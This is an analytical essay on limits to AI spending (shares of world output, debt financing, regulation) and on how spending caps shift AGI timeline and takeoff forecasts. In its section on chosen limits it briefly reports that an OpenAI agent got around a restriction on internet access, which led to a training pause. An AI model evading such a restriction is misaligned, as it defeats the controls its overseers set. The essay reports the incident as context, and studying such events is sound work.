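War production shows what an economy can do when its government directs it. US military spending was still under 2% of GDP in 1940. To expand it quickly, the government raised taxes, rationed goods and told car manufacturers to make tanks and aircraft. Military spending also included soldiers' pay, food and fuel, so it drew on almost every industry, whereas AI spending goes mainly to a few industries that are hard to expand.

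A share of one country's output doesn't translate directly into a share of the world's. A country can borrow from foreigners and import what it can't make, while the world as a whole can do neither. Poor countries also need most of their income for food and housing. If they contribute little, rich countries have to spend a larger share of their own output to reach any given share of GWP. Suppose the US pays for three-quarters of all AI spending:

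| Share of GWP | Amount the US pays | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | 3% |
| 3% | $2.9 trillion | 9% |
| 10% | $9.6 trillion | 29% |

On that assumption, spending 1% of GWP would be more than twice the telecoms boom and less than half the railway boom. Spending 3% would exceed the railway boom, and 10% would require something like wartime mobilisation unless AI had made the US much richer. Other rich countries and China could pay more, which would lower these shares. But the world invests only about a quarter of its output, including in houses, roads and factories, so 10% of GWP would take about two-fifths of all investment.

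### Limits that people choose

Companies and governments can also decide to spend less than they could. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments should coordinate on the speed of AI development.

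These events had no visible effect on investment. The small cut in the big cloud companies' combined forecast in October came from late deliveries to Microsoft. A developer that pauses training can use the same chips to serve customers, so a pause limits the size of training runs but not necessarily chip purchases. It would reduce spending only if it lasted long enough for companies to cancel orders.

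Limits on data centres would affect spending more directly. Reuters reports that the Democrats' win in November's US midterm elections raised concerns about tougher AI regulation and slower construction. Fitch says stricter conditions in Texas, Georgia and Ohio could delay projects. Those three states have more than half of all planned American data-centre capacity. But Teleborsa's *Fitch* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't expect regulatory uncertainty to reduce capital expenditure significantly in 2027.

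Developers could move some projects to other states or countries, though they would lose time and their place in the queue for power. A national limit would be harder to avoid. If the world's governments allowed only 30 gigawatts of new data centres a year, then at JPMorgan's figure of $46 billion per gigawatt, spending would stay near $1.4 trillion a year, about 1% of GWP. Companies would put more expensive chips into each gigawatt, so spending could still rise slowly.

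Governments can also encourage spending on AI. President Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and a commission that advises Congress has recommended a national programme to build AGI. A government that treated AI as essential to its security could lend money, speed up grid connections or buy computing power itself, which would weaken most of the limits described above. Forecasters who use a fixed cap are therefore also making assumptions about what governments will do.

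### Whether spending levels off in 2028

Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum, the JPMorgan analysts who made the debt forecast, expect AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then level off in 2028. Companies raise money for data centres in advance, so much of what they build in 2027 is already funded, and the money they raise that year is for 2028. Debt markets are approaching their limits just as companies need to raise that money. Charleyne Biondi and Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's say that if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, debt will rise and higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending. Fitch also expects AI investment to peak in 2027.

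If spending stayed at $1.4 trillion, its share of GWP would fall from just over 1% in 2027 to about 0.9% in 2031. Compute would still grow for several years. The stock of chips takes time to catch up after a boom in purchases, and it could more than triple. Each new generation of chips also provides more computing power for the same price. A plateau in spending would therefore slow AI progress less than one might expect.

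Hwang argues that spending will keep growing because, for the big cloud companies, the risk of investing too little outweighs the risk of investing too much. A company that builds too much can use the chips later or rent them out, but one that builds too little may permanently lose customers to a rival. He expects few cuts in 2027, because the companies have already committed much of the money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects Amazon Web Services to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He thinks its yearly revenue could reach $1 trillion within five to ten years. That would be about a third of what customers would have to pay to justify spending 1% of GWP on chips. However, Jassy has an interest in sounding confident, and some of that revenue would come from ordinary websites and databases.

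The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both expect more than $1 trillion of spending in 2027 and Hwang's argument about commitments offers little evidence about 2028. The growth case is stronger for the near future, since shortages were still holding spending down in 2026 and analysts have repeatedly underestimated spending. JPMorgan's argument is stronger after that, because the companies have already used most of their own cash flow, so they can't fund another such increase from it.

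For spending to stay at $1.4 trillion a year, customers would eventually have to pay about $2.3 trillion a year, around 70 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026. This estimate uses the earlier assumptions and supposes that 65% of spending goes on chips and other servers, as at Alphabet. Fitch says that recent developments have weakened the leading laboratories' power to set prices. If AI revenue falls well short of $2.3 trillion a year, spending is more likely to drop, as railway and telecoms investment did, than to settle at 1% of GWP.

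## What the caps imply for timelines

Whether a cap affects a forecast depends on when spending would reach it. Spending that starts at a share s of GWP reaches a cap s* after

$$t = \frac{\ln(s^{*}/s)}{g_S - g_Y}$$

years, where g_S and g_Y are the continuous growth rates of spending and of GWP. Suppose spending starts at 0.6% of GWP and grows 77% a year while GWP grows 5%. In continuous terms these rates are 57% and 5%, so the share grows at 52%. Spending reaches 1% of GWP in about 1 year, 3% in 3 years and 10% in 5.4 years. With Davidson's rates of 22% for spending and 3% for GWP, the share grows at only 19%, and the same caps are about 3, 8.5 and 15 years away.

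The next table repeats the calculation with the spending figures for 2026. GWP grows 5% a year.

| Measure of spending | Share of GWP in 2026 | Growth of spending | Years to 1% | Years to 3% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 0.57% | 78%, as in 2026 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Capital expenditure of nine cloud companies | 0.75% | 106%, as in 2026 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
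| The same nine companies | 0.75% | 60%, the forecast for 2027 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | 0.34% | 110%, as in the past year | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the choice of measure. Halving the starting share in the top row would add 1.3 years to each date, while halving the share's growth rate would delay reaching the 10% cap by more than five years.

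The big cloud companies have so little cash flow left that none of these growth rates can be relied on to last five years. If spending levels off in 2028, as JPMorgan expects, it will peak at just over 1% of GWP and never reach 3% or 10%. A forecaster who assumed a 10% cap and fast growth would then greatly overestimate spending, even though the cap would never have limited it.

### After spending reaches the cap

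Once spending reaches the cap, it grows only as fast as GWP, and any further progress has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* calculates the effect for Bio Anchors. Before the cap, effective compute grows at 84% a year, or 0.36 orders of magnitude. At the cap, growth in spending drops from 28% to 3%, so effective compute grows at 59% a year, or 0.26 orders of magnitude. An increase of four orders of magnitude takes 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

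Now suppose that two forecasters agree on everything except the cap, which one of them sets ten times higher. Their forecasts are identical until spending reaches the lower cap. After spending has reached the higher cap too, the largest run in one forecast is always ten times the size of the largest run in the other. The forecaster with the lower cap therefore expects any given size of run later, by the time it takes effective compute to grow tenfold. For caps that differ by a factor of k, the difference is

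$$\Delta t = \frac{\log_{10} k}{g}$$

years, where g is growth after the cap in orders of magnitude a year. At Bio Anchors' 0.26, a tenfold higher cap brings a distant threshold forward by 3.9 years.

Most later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than Cotra's, which makes the cap less important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table combines them with annual growth of 28% in FLOP per dollar (Davidson's figure for GPUs between 2006 and 2022) and 5% in GWP.

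| Algorithmic efficiency after the cap | Growth of effective compute, orders of magnitude a year | Most that a tenfold higher cap can save |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (28% continuous) | 0.26 | 3.9 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.32 | 3.1 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.54 | 1.8 years |
| 3-fold a year | 0.62 | 1.6 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1.14 | 0.9 years |

These are maximums, because a tenfold higher cap saves less time if AI crosses the threshold while spending is still rising towards that cap, and none if AI crosses it before spending reaches the lower cap. The next table gives the number of years from 2026 until the largest run's effective compute is 2, 4, 6 or 10 orders of magnitude above today's. It assumes that spending follows the trend of the four big American companies, algorithms improve threefold a year, and the run's share of world compute stays constant.

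| Orders of magnitude still needed | Cap of 1% | Cap of 3% | Cap of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 | 6.1 years | 5.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 6 | 9.3 years | 8.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 | 15.7 years | 15.0 years | 14.1 years |

Someone who thinks AGI needs only two more orders of magnitude can ignore the difference between a 3% cap and a 10% cap. Even if it needs ten, a cap of 1% instead of 10% changes the date by only 1.6 years.

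The same formula converts the disagreement between Cotra and Davidson into years. Davidson's cap on a single run is about four times Cotra's, or 0.6 orders of magnitude higher. The higher cap saves 2.3 years at the growth rate in Bio Anchors, but only one year if algorithms improve threefold a year. Even Davidson's older cap, twelve times Cotra's, would save only 1.7 years at this faster rate.

Uncertainty about how much compute advanced AI needs affects timelines far more than uncertainty about the cap. Raising the requirement tenfold delays reaching a distant threshold by as much as lowering the cap tenfold, and the range Bio Anchors gives for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend very little of it on estimating the cap.

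The slowdown also takes a while to arrive, because chips bought during the boom are still there afterwards. Dividing GATE's equation for the stock of compute by the stock Q gives its growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot Q}{Q} = \frac{I_q H}{Q} - \delta$$

The first term on the right is new compute as a fraction of the existing stock, and δ is the 30% of the stock lost each year. While spending grows 78% a year and chips improve at 28%, new compute and the stock both grow at a continuous rate of 86%. When spending reaches the cap, growth in new compute drops immediately to 33%. Growth in the stock slows more gradually, to 53% a year after one year and 42% after two. The stock eventually becomes 1.8 times as large as it would have been if its growth had slowed immediately, so it reaches distant thresholds about five months sooner.

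The Full Takeoff Model also separates yearly chip production from the stock of chips. When production speeds up after wake-up, the stock again takes time to follow, which Davidson says makes takeoff slightly slower.

### Why the cap on spending rarely matters in Davidson's model

After wake-up, growth in Davidson's model has four sources. World spending on compute grows 22% a year, and the largest run's share of that compute grows 75% a year. The other two sources, FLOP per dollar and algorithms, depend on research spending, which grows 17% a year for chips and 25% for software. Multiplying these rates by Davidson's returns to research, 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, eventually gives annual growth of 88% in FLOP per dollar and 31% in algorithmic efficiency.

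The 75% growth rate has the weakest support. Davidson started from an estimate that the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, or 210% a year. He subtracted 30% for cheaper computation and another 30% for growth in total spending on chips, which left about 150% for growth in AI's share of chips. He then lowered this to 75% because he expected engineering to get harder. Both 30% figures are rough, and AI used so few of the world's chips in 2012 that its share had plenty of room to grow.

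After wake-up, chips take years to reach an improvement rate of 88% a year. Progress in the model depends on all the research ever done, and a faster-growing annual budget changes that total only slowly. If cumulative research is growing at 6% a year when wake-up comes, FLOP per dollar improves at 31% a year at first, about 50% a year after five years and 66% after ten. Davidson puts the lag at more than ten years.

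The next table adds up the four rates at different times, leaving out any research done by AI. It assumes the run's share of compute can grow tenfold, which takes three years, and that total chip sales start at 0.75% of GWP, so they reach 10% after about 14 years.

| Time after wake-up | Spending | Run's share | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Total | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
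| At wake-up | 22% | 75% | 31% | 31% | 159% | 0.69 |
| 5 years | 22% | 0 | 50% | 31% | 103% | 0.45 |
| 14 years, before the cap on spending binds | 22% | 0 | 76% | 31% | 129% | 0.56 |
| 14 years, after it binds | 3% | 0 | 76% | 31% | 110% | 0.48 |

The cap on world spending, at 10% of GWP, removes only 19 of the 129 percentage points of growth. The cap on one run's share of compute removes 75, and does so eleven years earlier. The cap on the run is therefore the first one to question for anyone who wants to change the model's results.

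AI's own effect on the economy weakens the spending cap further. Davidson estimates that AI adds about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, f\, g_C$$

to the growth rate of GWP, where f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI does, g_C is the growth rate of effective compute, and a half is the share of world output that he assigns to cognitive labour. With effective compute growing at 100% a year, AI that does 45% of tasks adds 22 or 23 percentage points. Spending fixed at 10% of GWP would then grow faster than Davidson expects it to grow from human investment alone. He warns that bottlenecks would raise the 45%, since tasks that AI can't do would hold back the rest of the economy.

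All this helps explain why AGI usually arrives in his simulations before spending reaches 10% of GWP. A much lower cap could still matter, because at 22% growth, chip sales would reach a cap of 1% only a year and a half after wake-up.

The closest thing to a published test of the caps is in the blog post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. It describes runs of the Full Takeoff Model with faster growth in compute's share of GWP, both before and after wake-up, that left the caps themselves unchanged. The faster growth raised the maximum speed of takeoff. Takeoff speed is a different outcome from the date of AGI, so the test doesn't settle how much the caps matter for timelines.

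Better forecasts of when spending will reach its limits would help more than better estimates of the caps. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) recommends developing models that predict when investment, data, chips and energy will each stop growing fast enough, and comparing those limits with gains in efficiency. It lists this research under ordinary scaling, the path that most resembles the past few years.

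### If algorithms need growing compute

A cap that slows the growth of compute could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test their ideas on chips. The estimates so far leave this out by treating algorithmic progress as independent of spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the extreme case, in which compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress.

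They forecast the time horizon, a measure of AI agents developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in terms of how long people take to do it, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

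Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is compute for experiments. As in other models of research, a β above zero means that ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the effect of adding more research input at once.

If E keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and his co-authors also assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute. The past trends then imply that F is a power law, so that 1% more effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by γ per cent. Together these give

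$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

They estimate γ at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms were the same and only the compute varied. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The line flattened a little at the top, so extra compute may be worth less at larger scales, and they don't regard the test as decisive.

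They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which follow the past trend until about 2028 and grow more slowly after that. On these projections, AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after spending growth slows. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays would be even longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

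This changes the answer to how much a cap matters. In their model, a tenfold higher cap gives a developer ten times the compute and, eventually, algorithms that are about nine times as efficient. Growth after the cap is also slower, because algorithms can no longer improve threefold a year regardless of spending. Both effects scale with λ/β, which therefore cancels out:

$$\Delta t = \frac{(1+\lambda/\beta)\log_{10} k}{(1+\lambda/\beta)\, g_C} = \frac{\log_{10} k}{g_C}$$

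Here g_C is the growth rate of physical compute alone, in orders of magnitude per year. Once the cap is reached, physical compute grows only because chips get cheaper and the economy grows, so g_C is 0.14. The most time a tenfold higher cap can save rises from 1.6 years to 7.

The truth probably lies in between, because people also contribute to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and his co-authors add labour to the model, give it a weight of about two-thirds, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. With the same values, a tenfold higher cap saves 4.1 years, more than twice the estimate for algorithms that improve threefold a year regardless of compute. However, the staff would also have to grow almost elevenfold every five years.

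*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers further evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute. It finds that many efficiency gains depend on scale: efficiency has risen by a factor of tens of thousands for frontier developers, but by far less for those training small models. If so, a limit on compute would make it harder both to find better algorithms and to benefit from them. The threefold improvement assumed above may partly result from the boom in spending.

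The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the two as more separate. It warns that if AI investments don't earn enough revenue, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow substantially and progress would depend more on algorithms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, expects limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth somewhat and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

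That paper also explains why slower growth delays AI progress more than a lower starting point does. It starts from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assumes that the horizon doubles every 218 days. On that trend, AI reaches a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Starting with half of o1's horizon would add only 218 days, while a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years.

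The time horizon has grown faster since then. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although it later corrected recent values downward by up to a fifth. OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so its growth doesn't seem to have sped up to match. Either the same increase in compute now lengthens the time horizon more than it used to, or something other than compute is now driving part of the growth. In both cases, the dates for a one-month horizon are probably too late, and strict proportionality between compute and progress looks doubtful.

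### If AI does more of the research

Whitfill and his co-authors say openly that their main model rules out software progress that accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. If that can happen, a cap on spending might slow AI very little. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration, provided that human labour doesn't grow either. It occurs if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

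where C now stands for AI capabilities. The first factor is the return to research, which they measure as past growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by past growth in research effort. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities improve by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capabilities improve when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Multiplied together, they give the strength of the whole loop from better algorithms to better AI and back to better algorithms.

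They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their estimate, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They cite reports from AI engineers that suggest the gain has been about 9% since developers launched coding agents, and see ample evidence that it has been rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

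If 15% corresponds to a loop strength of one, 9% corresponds to 0.6. A loop of strength L multiplies the progress that comes from other sources by

$$\frac{1}{1-L}$$

which is 2.5 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.8. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can therefore still make AI progress much faster. But it magnifies a slowdown as well. If growth in compute and staff halves after a cap, progress halves too, unless L rises in the meantime. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 would be just enough to make up for the loss.

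A cap that binds in the early 2030s could have very different effects depending on how far AI has advanced by then. METR expected substantial automation of AI research once the time horizon reached tens of hours. In May 2026 it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest its tasks could measure reliably. If METR was right about the threshold, automation will be well under way before spending approaches 10% of GWP.

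Even a self-sustaining loop may stop after a while. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two steps each use half of the compute and AI can make only one of them more efficient, the total compute needed can't fall by more than half. Other improvements also have limits. Software that already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical performance, for example, can't do more than double that. Progress would then speed up for a while and fall back to the pace that compute and human researchers allow, and the cap would matter again.

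AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. In that case, a forecast of AI research under a cap would be little help in predicting when AI could do most jobs. The gap between the two rates of improvement could be large if other work depends on data that developers can't collect quickly, since faster algorithms wouldn't provide that data.

### Sudden jumps from unused room

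A developer still well below a cap can speed up suddenly, even though caps are usually a reason to expect slower progress. The largest run in 2025 could have been 1.1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude bigger before reaching Davidson's cap of 10% of the world's compute. Once spending has reached its cap, algorithms improving threefold a year take about two years to raise effective compute by that much. A developer that gained control of enough existing chips could get the same increase in a single run.

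How much this would achieve depends on what Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he wouldn't be surprised by one or eight. He gets there by weighing several weak comparisons:

- In the board game Go, going from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world took DeepMind's systems one to three orders of magnitude more training compute.
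- When he extrapolated the results of language models, the first test on which they would score 90% came four to five orders of magnitude before the last.
- Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', which suggests a gap of only one or two.

The comparison with Go probably underestimates the gap between AI that does 20% of cognitive work and AGI, because Go is one game and the economy needs thousands of different skills. But companies may find it impractical to automate a job until AI can do nearly all of it, which would make the gap smaller. The unused room in 2025 would cover about a third of a gap of four orders of magnitude, but would be enough to close a gap of one order of magnitude in a single training run.

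The room for a larger training run grows whenever the world's AI computing power grows faster than the largest run. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that this computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. If governments stopped training runs from getting bigger for two years but let companies keep buying chips, the room would grow elevenfold, and lifting the limit would allow a jump about one order of magnitude larger than was possible before. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, adds only about 5%. A limit on chip purchases wouldn't have this effect, since it would hold back the stock of chips as well as the runs.

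*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that using up the room for more spending early can make a jump worse, even though it leaves less room for spending to grow later. In its simple model, rapid takeoff begins once AI reaches a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach through more spending, better chips or better algorithms. If they get there mainly by spending more, they leave more algorithmic improvements undiscovered, and AIs doing research can then find these very quickly. A larger training run also leaves the developer with a larger computer on which to run copies of the AI.

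When the author tripled the pace at which developers used up their room to spend before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the speedup from having many copies of the same AI do research, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the size of that speedup, which nobody knows. The author spent 33 hours on the post and calls the figures illustrative. A commenter objected that the model treats the room to spend as fixed, when it doubles every couple of years as the world buys more AI chips. In the commenter's view, this makes using it up early more worthwhile than the model implies.

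In the post's model, if spending would reach its cap before takeoff even without early investment, investing early doesn't change the speed of takeoff. It only gives people more time to study capable systems. If takeoff would come before spending reaches the cap, the extra investment makes takeoff faster.
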